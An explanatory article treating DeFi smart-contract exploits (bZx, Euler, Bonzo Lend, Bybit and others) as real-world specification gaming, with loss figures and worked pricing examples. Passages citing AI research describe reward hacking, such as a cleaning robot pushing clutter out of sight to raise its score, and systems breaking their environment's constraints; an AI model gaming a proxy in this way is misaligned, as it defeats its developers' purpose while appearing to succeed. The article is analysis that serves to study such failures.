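# Smart contract exploits as a real-world record of specification gaming

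## What are smart contracts, and when is an exploit specification gaming?

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them automatically when its coded conditions are met. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers each keep a copy of, so that no single party can alter it unnoticed. Ethereum is the best-known blockchain that runs such programs. Developers have used smart contracts to build exchanges, lenders and investment funds that handle transactions without staff, which are together known as decentralised finance, or DeFi. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Werner, Perez and colleagues, 2021), puts the assets held in DeFi at about $600 million at the start of 2020 and over $25 billion a year later.

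The survey counted more than 20 major exploits over that same year, with total losses of over $130 million. In the first half of 2026, the security firm Blockaid verified 212 incidents and about $1.1 billion in losses, according to Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026). Many of these were thefts using stolen passwords and keys. In others, the contract paid out because someone had met its conditions, but those conditions did not accurately capture what the designers wanted.

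AI researchers call this problem specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal rule or objective while defeating its purpose. They have seen it in programs that learned to collect points without doing the task. People have gamed smart contracts in the same way since 2016 and taken large sums. Because blockchains are public, the dates and prices are on record, often with a published post-mortem. The neutral word for someone who profits this way is "exploiter", since courts have disagreed on whether the conduct is criminal.

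### A lending contract, part by part

Picture a contract that lends dollars, or rather dollar tokens. A token is an entry in a contract's books that people can hold and trade like a coin, and some tokens, such as USDC, have an issuer who backs each one with a dollar. Savers deposit dollar tokens in the contract and earn interest. Borrowers take them out. The borrowers are pseudonymous, so the contract cannot check their credit or send a bailiff after them, and it asks for collateral instead: assets deposited to secure the loan, which the contract values by its own rule. Say it lends up to 75% of that value. Someone who deposits 10 units of a token priced at $100 has collateral worth $1,000 and can borrow $750. In general,

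debt ≤ 0.75 × quantity of collateral × reported price.

Because prices can fall, there is a further rule for liquidation, the forced sale of collateral. Suppose the threshold is 80%. Once the $750 debt exceeds 80% of the collateral's value, which happens when the token drops below $93.75, anybody may pay off the debt and take the collateral at a discount. The discount pays outsiders to step in, which is necessary because a contract runs only when an outside transaction triggers it and so cannot start the sale itself. Werner and colleagues describe outsiders called keepers, whom protocols pay to do tasks like this.

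The borrower sends the request as a transaction, a signed instruction that goes out to the network and usually waits in a public queue. On Ethereum, the participants who propose and confirm batches of transactions, called blocks, are validators. A validator picks transactions from the queue and chooses their order in the block, and that order can be worth money. (The 2021 survey uses the term "miners", who did this work on Ethereum until 2022.) Every computer on the network then runs the contract's code on those transactions in that order and arrives at the same balances.

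One transaction may contain many operations and involve several contracts. It is atomic, meaning that either all the operations take effect or the network cancels all of them. For example, a borrower can deposit collateral, borrow dollars and exchange them for something else in one transaction, and if the exchange fails, the network cancels the deposit and the loan too. Atomicity keeps contracts from getting stuck halfway through a series of operations. It also makes flash loans possible. A flash loan requires no collateral, but the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. If the borrower doesn't, the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

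The $100 price often comes from a liquidity pool, a contract that holds two or more assets and quotes prices from the ratio of its holdings. A pool with 1,000 tokens and $100,000 quotes $100 a token. In the most common design, the product of the two holdings has to stay constant, so a buyer who puts in $10,000 gets about 91 tokens, and the pool, now holding $110,000 and about 909 tokens, quotes $121. In a pool a hundred times as deep, the same purchase would barely change the price. Normally, other traders notice when a pool's price differs from the price elsewhere and trade against the difference until it closes, but they can't act in the middle of an atomic transaction.

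The lending contract needs the price, but it can read only data already on its own blockchain. An oracle is a mechanism that supplies a contract with information from outside it, usually a price. Some oracles copy the quote of a liquidity pool on the same chain. Others rely on a company or a group of reporters who gather prices from exchanges elsewhere and post them with a cryptographic signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. As Werner and colleagues point out, a contract cannot verify off-chain data itself. Its designers must either trust the reporter or make honest reporting more profitable than lying.

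People also chose the 75% lending limit. At first, the founding team usually makes such choices, and the survey compares it to a benevolent dictator who has promised to step down. The team usually does so by issuing a governance token, a tradable token whose holders vote on the protocol's code and treasury. (A "protocol" is a set of contracts that together offer one service.) Whoever holds enough of these tokens can change the lending limit, accept new kinds of collateral or spend the treasury.

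Different people can write each of these parts. Contracts can call one another freely, so enthusiasts call them "Money Legos". The lending contract may read an oracle that someone else wrote. That oracle may copy its price from a pool that strangers fund, and the pool may trade a token with its own rules. Werner and colleagues warn that contracts can interact in a vast number of ways, and that anyone who combines them takes on the burden of understanding those interactions.

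### Public, hard to change, run without judgement

Every computer on the network has to run a contract's code to check the result, so the machine-readable form is public from the first day. Developers generally publish the source code as well, because savers want to know what they are depositing into. An exploiter can therefore study the rules for as long as they like, and most of these services are open to anyone without permission.

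The code at a given blockchain address can't be changed unless its designers built in a way to replace it, such as a vote or a set of keys with special powers. Designers have good reason to limit these powers, because depositors who trust a contract that nobody can alter will trust it less if five people can. But this also means that mistakes can become permanent. In August 2020, the YAM protocol, which had attracted almost $500 million within a very short time, turned out to contain an arithmetic error. Its code multiplied two scaled-up numbers without scaling the product back down. As Werner and colleagues recount, the error made it impossible for any vote to reach its quorum, so nobody could release the treasury. Nobody stole the money, but more than $750,000 has been stuck there since.

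Smart contracts also cannot exercise judgement. A loan officer who hears that the collateral sold this morning for a tenth of its stated price can call someone to check before lending. A lending contract multiplies quantity by price, compares the result with the debt and pays out. Its users wanted a lender that cannot play favourites or change its mind, so the designers have to put everything they care about into the calculation beforehand. People in human institutions routinely make up for bad rules by declining to apply them in absurd cases, but a smart contract can make such exceptions only if somebody programmed them in.

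### Rule, proxy and purpose

Specification gaming requires a rule, a purpose and a proxy, which people often conflate. The rule is what the code does. The purpose is what the designers wanted the rule to achieve. The proxy is the measurable quantity the rule uses in place of what the designers care about. In the lending contract, the designers want savers to get their money back. No program can measure that in advance, because it depends on what a buyer would pay for the collateral when the market is bad. The rule therefore uses the quantity of collateral multiplied by its reported price.

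| Rule | Proxy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lend up to 75% of the collateral's value | Quantity × reported price | Savers get their money back |
| Carry out a proposal that wins the vote | Governance tokens voting for it | People with a stake in the protocol decide its future |
| Pay out when enough keyholders have signed | Valid signatures | The owners consent to the payment |

Any rule that a machine applies needs a proxy, and on most days the reported price tracks recoverable value well enough. Problems arise when someone finds a cheap way to change the proxy without serving the rule's purpose, or while undermining it. If someone pushes the pool's quoted price from $100 to $1,000 for an instant, a lending contract that reads the pool will lend $7,500 against collateral that nobody would buy for more than $1,000. The borrower then abandons the collateral and keeps the loan.

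The term "specification gaming" and the worry about it come from AI. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about learning systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a household robot whose owner wants everything in its proper place. The robot's reward measures visible clutter, so it may push things under tables and into the wrong cupboards. Specification gaming is usually called reward hacking when it is done by an AI system that is trained on, or given, a reward or score. The robot and the borrower can both raise a number that stands in for a state of affairs without bringing about that state of affairs.

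### Three kinds of loss

To find out how rules fail, it is more useful to divide the losses in this business into three classes than to call nearly every large one a "hack", as newspapers do.

(a) An exploit is specification gaming when every rule runs as written but the outcome defeats the rules' purpose. The borrower who pushes up the pool's quoted price is an example, provided the designers deliberately made the contract use that price.

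(b) The code departed from its own written design. Suppose that under the lending protocol's written design, withdrawn collateral no longer counts towards a loan, but the programmer forgot to subtract it. A borrower who withdraws the collateral and keeps borrowing is exploiting a bug. YAM's missing division is a very clear case of such a bug, though nobody exploited it.

(c) An outsider used stolen keys or forged data. If a thief copies the oracle operator's secret key and signs a price of $1,000, the lending contract makes the same bad loan as in (a), but the fault is not in its code.

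The first question is whether the exploiter needed anything that the system did not offer to every user, such as a stolen key or control of somebody's computer. If so, the case belongs to class (c). This question has to come first because "the contract ran as written" is true of almost every case in (c), since a contract can verify a signature but cannot verify who used the key. If the exploiter needed nothing of that kind, the second question is whether the code did what its designers had written down that it would do. The case is specification gaming only if it did and the result was still a disaster by the designers' own standards.

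Werner and colleagues classify the same events differently. They call a risk "technical" when an exploiter can make a riskless profit by using the structure of the blockchain, typically within a single transaction or block, and "economic" when the problem lies in the incentives of the people involved. This division is useful for judging whether the market has time to react, but its categories don't correspond to the three classes. A riskless profit inside one transaction can come from a typing error or from a rule that worked exactly as its author intended, and those are different events for the study of specification gaming.

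### Bybit, Ostium and Bonzo Lend

The largest cryptocurrency theft in history is a clear case of intrusion. On 21 February 2025, about $1.5 billion left Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a multi-signature wallet, a contract that pays out only when several keyholders have approved. The keyholders used a website, Safe{Wallet}, to view and sign their transactions. In Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, Andrew Fierman of the analysis firm Chainalysis says the attackers took over a Safe{Wallet} developer's computer and altered the website's code, so that the signers' screens showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets while a different transaction went to their signing devices. The signers approved it without checking the full details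 on the device. According to a Safe Ecosystem Foundation statement (2025), outside researchers who reviewed the incident found no vulnerability in the wallet's smart contracts.

The Bybit hack belongs in class (c), although in the abstract it resembles specification gaming. The rule required signatures as a proxy for consent, and the attackers obtained the signatures without the consent. But no user of the wallet contract could have produced that result through the operations it offered. The attackers had to take over a machine that the contract's rules did not cover, then deceive the people who held the keys. A better signature rule might have helped, even though the attack did not target the rule.

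The Ostium exploit is a smaller example of the same class, and a useful one because it involved a false price. Ostium runs an exchange for perpetuals, which are bets with no closing date on the price of an asset, and it pays winning traders from a vault funded by other investors. On 15 July 2026 someone drained 23.75 million USDC from that vault. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) reports the company's post-mortem, which says the attacker broke into Ostium's ordinary servers outside the blockchain and submitted fraudulent bitcoin prices by a route that the contracts already recognised. The attacker then opened and closed positions at those prices and collected artificial profits. Traders' own collateral was held in separate contracts and was not taken. Ostium said it had no evidence of a fault in its contract code.

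A company in that position would rather blame a break-in than a flaw in its own contract, so the verdict deserves some caution. An earlier brief, SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026), also reports that the price infrastructure was compromised, but it too relies on the company's announcement. Still, the company's account is specific and nothing published contradicts it, so (c) is the reasonable category. If the attacker had moved the real price of bitcoin on a real market and the contracts had accurately reported it, the vault would have lost money in the same way, but the case would have belonged to (a).

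The Bonzo Lend exploit is hard to classify. Bonzo Lend is a lending protocol on the Hedera network that works much like the contract with the 75% limit. It took the price of a minor token called SAUCE from an oracle run by another company, Supra. Late on 10 July 2026, US Eastern time, an exploiter deposited 250 SAUCE, worth a few dollars, and then submitted a price update that overstated the token's value by a factor of about a trillion. According to The Block's *Hedera lending protocol Bonzo Lend hit for $9 million* (2026), Supra's verifier, itself a smart contract, should have rejected the update because its signature was plainly invalid, but a flaw in the check let it through. Within seconds the exploiter had borrowed about $9.05 million against the deposit. The correct price returned 45 minutes later, and Bonzo paused lending five minutes after that. A second person borrowed about $1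 million before the pause, then got in touch and promised to return it.

One argument for class (c) is that the price was forged data, submitted by someone with no authority to set it, and that Bonzo's contracts only read it. BlockSec's *~$36M Lost* (2026), a weekly bulletin from a security firm, concludes that the incident was "an oracle-verification failure, not a lending-pool accounting bug". The argument for class (b) is that nobody stole a key or broke into a server. The exploiter used an operation open to the public, and the verifier contract failed to perform its only function. Supra's chief executive, Joshua Tobkin, said in remarks quoted in Rekt's *Bonzo Finance* that the faulty verifier had been publicly visible on the blockchain for two years.

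The disagreement is mostly about where the system ends. From Bonzo's perspective, Supra is a separate system, and the false message came from outside. Bonzo drew the line there in its bug bounty, the reward it offers to people who report faults, which excluded third-party contracts, as Rekt notes. To a saver, the lender and its oracle are one system, and part of it did not work as designed. The second view seems better for learning about rules, since the failed check was itself a coded rule and better code would have stopped the loss. Bonzo is not a case of specification gaming on either view, because nobody ever intended the verifier to accept an invalid signature.

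Even when an exploit is an intrusion, the system's design may be partly at fault. In April 2026 attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO by forging a message between two blockchains, and Unchained reports that the system relied on a single verifier to confirm such messages. OpenZeppelin's *Lessons from KelpDAO Hack* argues that requiring two independent verifiers to agree would have made the attack ineffective. The forgery puts the case in (c), but using one verifier instead of two was a choice about the system's rules.

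Blockaid attributes 74% of the funds stolen in the first half of 2026 to intrusion through compromised credentials, keys and supporting infrastructure, although exploits of the contracts themselves were more numerous. The headline totals for "DeFi hacks" are therefore a poor measure of specification gaming. The remaining quarter is not a reliable measure either, because contract exploits include both rules that were gamed and code that was simply wrong.

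### Why the line between a gamed rule and a bug is contested

Saying that code departed from its design requires a design to compare it with, and often there is hardly any. A young protocol may have an explanatory web page, a few comments in the source and the founders' recollections, none of which is likely to mention the case that went wrong. If the code is the only complete statement of the rules, it cannot depart from them, and class (b) is empty by definition. If instead the designers' unwritten intentions count as part of the design, every unwelcome outcome is a bug and class (a) is empty. The three-way test avoids both results by requiring a *written* design, so its answer depends on how much the designers wrote down.

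Contracts that rely on other people's contracts make this worse, because each contract can match its own description while the combined system matches none. Werner and colleagues describe a pool on the exchange Uniswap that traded a token called imBTC and lost roughly $300,000. imBTC followed a standard under which a transfer notifies the recipient and briefly hands over control. An exploiter used that interval to act again before the pool had finished updating its records. The notification was a documented feature of the token, and although Uniswap did not support tokens of that standard, anyone could open a pool for one. Security specialists reasonably classify the exploit as a well-known type of coding fault, since the remedy is a familiar programming practice. Still, it is hard to find a statement in anyone's design that the code violated.

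Another borderline case is Summer.fi, an investment service that spreads deposits over several underlying funds, which lost about $6 million on 6 July 2026. One of its holdings had become largely worthless after another firm collapsed, and the managers were winding it down. They had barred new deposits into the holding but had not yet removed it from the sum that determined the price of Summer.fi's own shares. That sum still valued the holding near its original price, and an exploiter used the stale valuation to cash in shares for more than they were worth. BlockSec calls this an operational failure rather than a code bug. The code calculated the sum as written, so the case is closest to (a), but the loss also depended on the managers not yet having removed the holding from the sum.

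In the AI literature, Dharna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between systems that game the training signal, satisfying the letter of the task, and systems that break the intended constraints of their environment and do what the developers had thought impossible. They describe these categories as somewhat overlapping. A flaw in a simulator's physics is a bug to its developers, but to the system being trained it is as much a part of the environment as gravity.

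The money at stake intensifies this dispute. Since The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contract, was drained in 2016, exploiters have had strong reason to describe what they did as permitted use of the rules, and the people who lost money to call it theft by way of a bug. Both sides usually make their case after the exploit, when a favorable account of what the designers meant is worth millions.

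The fix is often better evidence of whether an exploit was a bug or specification gaming than anything either party says. If the fix makes the code do what was already documented, the exploit was probably a bug. Supra's new checks, for example, make the verifier reject updates that its signers never approved, which was always the verifier's purpose. The exploit was probably specification gaming if the designers have to add a rule they had never stated. BlockSec recommended such rules after the Summer.fi loss, advising that retired holdings be left out of the total and the rest valued at what they would actually sell for.

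## How did flash loans turn small flaws into large losses?

A borrower needs about $216,000 to push the quoted price from $100 to $1,000 in the small pool described earlier, which holds 1,000 tokens and $100,000. In a pool a hundred times as deep, the same change takes about $21.6 million. Few people have that much money available, so before 2020 a designer could reasonably count the expense as protection, even if nobody wrote it down as a rule. Flash loans removed that protection by letting people borrow the money for a small fee, as long as they repaid it within the same transaction. The lending protocol Aave charged 0.09% in 2020, so borrowing the $216,000 would have cost about $195, and borrowing the $21.6 million about $19,500.

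### A loan that cannot default

Before the transaction ends, the lender's contract checks that the borrower has repaid the loan plus the fee. If not, the whole transaction fails and the loan never takes effect, though the borrower still pays the network's processing fee. The lender can lose money only through a flaw in its own code or in the blockchain, so it has no reason to check who the borrower is or to cap the loan below its total funds.

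The idea of flash loans dates from 2018, according to the Bank of Canada staff paper *Risk-Free Uncollateralized Lending in Decentralized Markets* (Mandin, 2025). The developers of Marble, a lender on Ethereum, wanted to let people without capital profit from price differences between exchanges. Aave put the idea into practice, making its first flash loan, for $33.10, on 17 January 2020. By that September it was offering more than $1 billion, according to *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2020). A variant called a flash mint needs no pool of deposits, because the issuer of a token creates new units for the length of the transaction and destroys them at the end. MakerDAO, which issues the dollar token Dai, caps the amount by vote. An issuer with no cap could lend up to the largest number the software can store.

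Most flash loans do no harm. Mandin counted nearly 24 million of them on 11 blockchains by January 2025, with a combined value of over $3 trillion. This total is far larger than the deposits themselves because the same money is lent repeatedly. More than three-quarters of the loans were for arbitrage, which means buying an asset on one market and selling it for more on another. In one example from Qin and colleagues, a trader borrowed about $2 million in July 2020, exchanged one dollar-pegged token for another and back again on two markets, and kept about $16,000. Trades like this bring prices on different markets closer together. Flash loans also let outsiders without capital carry out liquidations.

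Mandin describes the choice between a flash loan and one's own money with a small model. A trader comes across a profitable opportunity with probability ρ and needs an amount A to take it, made up of their own capital K and a flash loan F. The trader maximises

ρ[π(A) − F(R_f + θ_f)] − K·R, subject to F + K ≥ A.

Here π(A) is the profit, R the interest lost by keeping capital idle, R_f the flash-loan fee and θ_f the additional network cost. Idle capital loses interest whether or not an opportunity turns up, while a flash loan costs money only when one does, so the flash loan is cheaper whenever ρ(R_f + θ_f) is less than R. This favors exploiters even more than arbitrageurs, because someone who might find one serious flaw in a lifetime has a tiny ρ and little reason to keep millions idle while waiting for it.

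The check at the end of a flash loan protects only the lender. Every other contract the borrower uses is exposed to someone who briefly controls a very large sum. The designers of those contracts had often relied on a manipulator having to own a fortune and put it at risk, because other traders would trade against the false price at the manipulator's expense. Qin and colleagues compare an atomic transaction to a lock on all the markets it touches, which nobody else can use until it finishes. People with enough money of their own can use this lock without a flash loan, but flash loans make it available to everyone else.

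### The two bZx exploits

The first two big exploits came less than a month after that $33.10 loan. Both hit bZx, a protocol for lending and margin trading, which is betting on prices with borrowed money. Qin and colleagues reconstructed them from the public record.

On 15 February 2020, an exploiter took a flash loan of 10,000 ether (Ethereum's currency), worth about $2.6 million. They used part of it to place a leveraged bet at bZx that ether would fall against WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. To open the bet, bZx had to buy WBTC, partly with its lenders' ether, and it bought from a Uniswap pool that was much too small for the order. It paid about 110 ether per WBTC, when the price a moment earlier had been under 37. The exploiter, who had borrowed WBTC elsewhere, sold it at the inflated price, repaid the flash loan, and bought the WBTC back at ordinary prices over the next two days.

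The exploiter made a profit of about $350,000 and paid $132 in network fees. bZx's lenders lost 2,331 ether, nearly twice the 1,194 that the exploiter gained. Most of the difference stayed in the distorted pool for whoever traded the price back first. bZx's contracts contained a check meant to stop it from opening a bet that already had a negative value, but the code did not invoke the check properly. The flaw was therefore a bug, class (b) in the scheme set out earlier.

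The exploit of 18 February is a better example of specification gaming. bZx accepted a token called sUSD, which is meant to be worth a dollar, as collateral and valued it by its price on two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. An exploiter borrowed 7,500 ether from bZx itself and spent about 900 of it on sUSD at those exchanges, which raised the price there to about two and a half times the token's actual value. They then bought more sUSD elsewhere at the normal price and deposited all their sUSD as collateral. bZx lent them about 6,800 ether against collateral worth about 4,100. All of bZx's checks ran, but they relied on the price in two thin markets as a proxy for what the collateral would fetch, and the exploiter had inflated that price.

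Lenders lost about 2,700 ether and the exploiter kept about 2,380, a profit that Qin and colleagues put at about $600,000. The exploiter spent the remaining 320 or so ether distorting the price, so lenders lost more than eight ether for each one spent this way. Qin and colleagues calculated that both exploiters could have made more from the same two flaws, over $829,500 and $1.1 million.

### Were the loans to blame?

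Anyone who already owned $3 million in ether could have carried out either exploit without a flash loan. Qin and colleagues call flash loans "merely a mechanism that accelerates these attacks", and *Flash Loan Attacks*, by the security firm Hacken, calls them an amplifier. Mandin makes a similar point about exploits in general, that the flaws are in the contracts but show only when someone brings a large amount of money.

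In the bZx exploits, the flaw and the markets around it determined how much an attacker could take, and the loan determined who could take it. About 3,000 of the 7,500 ether borrowed in the second exploit went unused. *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, the researchers' plain-language summary on Hacking Distributed, reports that more capital would not have raised the return on either exploit because the exchanges involved were too shallow.

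Still, calling flash loans an "amplifier" slightly understates their role. A contract might be safe as long as nobody can command $20 million for an instant. In 2019 its designers might have judged that good enough, perhaps correctly. A year later the contract would have been unsafe, though nobody had changed it. The weakness seems to have been there all along, in an assumption that nobody had written into the code, and flash loans made that assumption nearly free to violate. They also reduced the cost of failure, because a borrower whose plan fails loses only the network fee, while someone trading their own money over several hours could lose most of it.

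Qin and colleagues declined to call flash loans malicious or benign in themselves. They suggested that an attacker profits from a distortion created artificially within the same transaction, while an arbitrageur profits from a price gap that already existed. This is close to the difference between gaming a proxy and using it. By the time of the later version of their paper, exploits funded by flash loans had cost over $100 million.

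### Euler and the missing check

Euler, another lending protocol, lost far more in March 2023, though no one faked a price. It had a reputation for caution. It offered $1 million to anyone who reported a critical fault and had $10 million of insurance, and Rekt's *Euler Finance* lists six auditors, outside firms paid to review code.

A lending protocol's most important invariant, or condition that must hold after every transaction, is that a user's collateral covers the user's debt. In Euler's code, each operation that moved a user's assets had to run this check itself before finishing. Jon Stephens, chief executive of the auditing firm Veridise, notes that the operations for depositing, withdrawing and transferring did so. Euler later added an operation called donateToReserves that lacked the check. It let users give some of their collateral to the protocol's reserves without reducing their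 debt.

Euler's developers added the function as part of a repair. About a year before the exploit, a friendly hacker had reported a fault that could let someone steal the first deposit in a new market. The fault would probably have led to minimal losses, according to a co-founder's account that Euler published. The developers fixed it for new markets, but some existing ones had an internal exchange rate that needed a different correction, which a donation could make. Nobody asked what would happen if a user donated so much that they could no longer cover their debt, presumably because no ordinary user would want to.

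Euler's liquidation rules made it possible to profit from ruining one's own loan. Whoever liquidated a loan got its collateral at a discount, which grew as the loan got worse, up to 20%. Euler also let people borrow heavily against their own deposits. The exploiter used flash loans to build enormous positions, donated collateral to make them eligible for liquidation, and then liquidated them from a second account. The discount was worth more than the donation. Euler lost about $197 million, most of it within about 20 minutes, and its depositors bore the unpaid debt.

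The missing check makes this a case of class (b), since the operation broke a condition that the rest of the code enforced. But the liquidation discount worked as its designers had intended. It was meant to pay outsiders for clearing up bad loans, and the only test for an outsider that the contract could apply was whether the account was different. So the exploit also involved some specification gaming, and Stephens argues that the missing check would not have been profitable on its own. The flash loans made the exploit large, because without them the exploiter would have earned a similar margin on only their own funds.

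Omniscia, one of the six audit firms, said in its post-mortem that the donation feature was outside the scope of all its audits and that another firm had reviewed it, CryptoPotato reports. Euler says that firm was also its insurer and so had up to $10 million of its own money at stake. Stephens thinks the fault was easy to miss because auditors reviewing an upgrade mostly read the new code. The omission was in the new code, but the profit came from the borrowing limit and the discount in the old code. Stephens sells more thorough audits and has an interest in saying this, but the explanation fits what happened.

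Euler recovered the money over three weeks by putting pressure on the exploiter. Its team wrote to them in messages attached to blockchain transactions, and on 14 March demanded 90% of the money within a day, or it would offer $1 million for information leading to an arrest. The exploiter responded erratically, sending 100 ether to a depositor who had begged for their life savings, then some to an address that the US Treasury had attributed to a North Korean hacking group. On 25 March the exploiter returned about $90 million in a single transfer. A few days later a message signed "Jacob" apologised, and the last large payments arrived on 3 April. Because the price of ether had risen, the returned assets were worth about $240 million. Morrison Foerster (2023), the law firm that helped to negotiate the return, counted it among the largest recoveries in DeFi's history.

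Euler has kept its methods secret, so it is hard to say which part of the pressure worked. Its co-founder believed from early on that the exploiter was inexperienced, partly because they had left their first transaction exposed long enough for someone else's trading program to copy it. In private messages, the exploiter said the attack had been hypothetical until the last minute and they had not been sure it would work. If that is true, a beginner with almost no capital took $197 million that a professional would probably have kept, and could hardly have done so before flash loans.

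### How much flash-loan exploits have cost

In the *Journal of Financial Crime*, Tim Hall of the University of Winchester and Remo Stieger, formerly of the firm SyntiFi Risk Intelligence, published the most systematic count of flash-loan attacks. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *Flash loan attackers are ditching oracle manipulation for protocol logic exploits* that they scanned 20.63 billion transactions on seven blockchains. They found 254 successful attacks on DeFi between February 2020 and July 2024, which cost $6.568 billion. Flash loans featured in 72 of these attacks (28%), which accounted for $1.211 billion of the losses (18%).

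Flash loans can turn a small flaw into a large loss, but the average flash-loan attack took about $17 million, less than the average of about $29 million for other attacks. Losses varied widely, from $80,000 to $197 million per attack, and attacks that took $10 million or more made up over 88% of the total. More than 80% of the losses were on Ethereum.

Hall and Stieger sorted the attacks into 14 types, which fall into two broad groups. Some manipulate a price feed, as in the second bZx exploit, and the others abuse the protocol's own logic, as in Euler's case. Four types account for more than 81% of the losses: price-feed attacks, exploits of donation functions, re-entrancy (acting again before a contract has finished updating its records), and a single $181 million governance attack, in which an exploiter borrowed enough votes to take the treasury of a protocol called Beanstalk. Logic exploits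 caused 28% of flash-loan losses up to January 2022 and 55% after that.

The change is probably real, but a few events strongly affect it. Euler accounts for 16% of all losses in the study and Beanstalk for 15%, and both fall in the second period. Without one or two large exploits, the second figure could be quite different. The shift also matters for defence, because a better price feed doesn't protect a protocol whose fault is in its own accounting.

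Hall and Stieger conclude that flash-loan attacks are significant "but not existential". They note that losses exceeded 0.5% of the amount borrowed through flash loans in only one six-month period, and that use of the loans kept growing. This measure makes losses look small because repeated lending of the same deposits inflates the amount borrowed, while depositors care about losses as a share of what they put in. The conclusion still seems right for DeFi as a whole, but it may not hold for a single protocol. The exchange Bunni lost $8.4 million to a flash-loan exploit and shut down in October 2025, saying that it could not afford to relaunch securely.

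Other counts cover different periods and differ in what they include. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (Saggers, Alemu and Mnohoghitnei, 2023), a Bank of England staff blog post, gives a total for all DeFi thefts that is close to Hall and Stieger's, though its count ends more than a year earlier. *Mapping the DeFi Crime Landscape* (Carpentier-Desjardins, Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, 2023) covers profit-driven crime across the whole cryptocurrency business and reports a much larger sum. For more recent years, *FlashShield* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) counts reported flash-loan cases, and CryptoSlate's *DeFi's old hack vectors are fading* summarises a review by the bug-bounty company Immunefi.

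| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and Stieger, in Chowdhary | February 2020 to July 2024 | Flash-loan attacks on seven blockchains | 72 attacks, $1.211 billion |
| Hall and Stieger, in Chowdhary | February 2020 to July 2024 | All successful DeFi attacks | 254 attacks, $6.568 billion |
| Saggers and colleagues | To May 2023 | All thefts from DeFi | At least $6.5 billion |
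| Carpentier-Desjardins and colleagues | 2017 to 2022 | Crime across cryptocurrency | At least $30 billion, a third of it in DeFi |
| Huang and colleagues | To November 2025 | Reported flash-loan attacks | 135 attacks |
| Immunefi, in CryptoSlate | 2020 and 2025 | Flash-loan share of DeFi losses | 54% in 2020, under 1% in 2025 |

Immunefi's figures seem to show that the problem has almost disappeared, while Hall and Stieger's show it changing form. Much of the contradiction comes from how they classify attacks. Immunefi counts logic exploits separately, and they made up 89.1% of losses in 2025. Hall and Stieger class an exploit like Euler's, in which a flash loan magnified a fault in the protocol's logic, as a flash-loan attack, but Immunefi could easily class it as a logic exploit. Immunefi's review does show that the simpler kind of flash-loan attack has become rare. Total losses also fell,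 from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024.

Published totals for 2026 mostly combine all exploits, but flash loans still appear in individual cases. In November, someone took about $308,000 from MORE, a lending protocol on the Flow network. EconoTimes' *MORE’s Wrapped Flow (WFLOW) Reserve Loses About $308,000 in Exploit* reports that Blockaid linked the loss to a loan whose collateral was liquidated after a flash loan, leaving too little to cover the debt.

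## How were price feeds made to report prices nobody would pay?

In the second bZx exploit, a lender valued collateral at a price that the borrower had just distorted with a flash loan. The weakness was in the price feed, and people have since exploited the same weakness on a much larger scale with their own money. One of them took over $100 million from Mango Markets in October 2022, years after security researchers had understood the problem. It happened again in August 2026, when a similar exploit emptied Tectonic, the largest lender on the Cronos blockchain. TRM Labs described the trend in the headline *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High*.

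### A quote is not a sale price

A lending contract uses the reported price as a proxy for what the collateral would fetch if the lender had to sell it. But that price is for a small trade made just now, whereas the lender would be selling the borrower's whole deposit later.

Zbandut and Goldstein (2026), in *Vault as a credit instrument*, call the difference between an oracle's price and the execution price "oracle execution divergence". They treat it as a source of loss to depositors separate from deliberate manipulation. They also point out that ordinary secured lending relies on pricing agents with some discretion, while DeFi lenders rely on oracle networks.

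The difference is easy to calculate for a constant-product pool, the common design described earlier. Xiong, Liu and Li (2026), in *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi*, give its rule as

x × y = k,

where x and y are the quantities of the two assets and k is a constant. Take a pool with 1,000 tokens and $1,000, and ignore fees. The constant is 1,000,000 and the quote is $1 a token. Now someone spends $1,000 on tokens. The pool holds $2,000, so it must keep 500 tokens for the product to stay the same, and the buyer receives the other 500. The quote is now $2,000 divided by 500, or $4.

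The token is worth no more than before, and nobody has paid $4 for one. The buyer paid an average of $2 per token, and $4 is what the next tiny purchase would cost.

| | Tokens in the pool | Dollars in the pool | Quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | $1,000 | $1.00 |
| If someone spends $1,000 on tokens | 500 | $2,000 | $4.00 |
| If someone sells 500 tokens instead | 1,500 | $667 | $0.44 |

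The last row shows that the quote can mislead a lender even when everybody is honest. At $1 each, 500 tokens should bring in $500, but selling them all into this pool brings in only $333. A lender holding a large deposit of a thinly traded token has therefore overvalued it from the start.

More generally, spending s dollars in a pool that holds y dollars multiplies the quote by (1 + s/y)². Because the quote rises with the square of the dollars in the pool, a purchase that is large relative to the pool disproportionately raises the quoted value of every token of that kind, including those deposited with lenders elsewhere.

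### When moving a price pays

The buyer in the example spent $1,000 but holds 500 tokens in return. If they sell the tokens back before anyone else trades, as they can within an atomic transaction, they recover the full $1,000 (less fees in a real pool). Otherwise, other traders sell tokens into the pool until the quote returns to $1. The buyer's tokens are then worth $500 at that quote, a loss of $500.

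Suppose this buyer already owns another 2,000 tokens, and a lender with the 75% limit takes its price from the pool. Those tokens support a loan of $1,500 when the pool's price is $1, and $6,000 when it is $4. The buyer borrows the $6,000 and never repays it. Giving up the collateral loses the buyer at most $2,000 and the trade loses at most $500, which leaves a profit of at least $3,500. The savers are left with 2,000 tokens, which would fetch about $667 if the lender sold them into the pool after the price had settled.

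The general condition is that a price feed is unsafe when moving it costs less than the contract will pay out on the strength of it. For a lender, this can be written as

C < min(λ·q·p′, B) − v.

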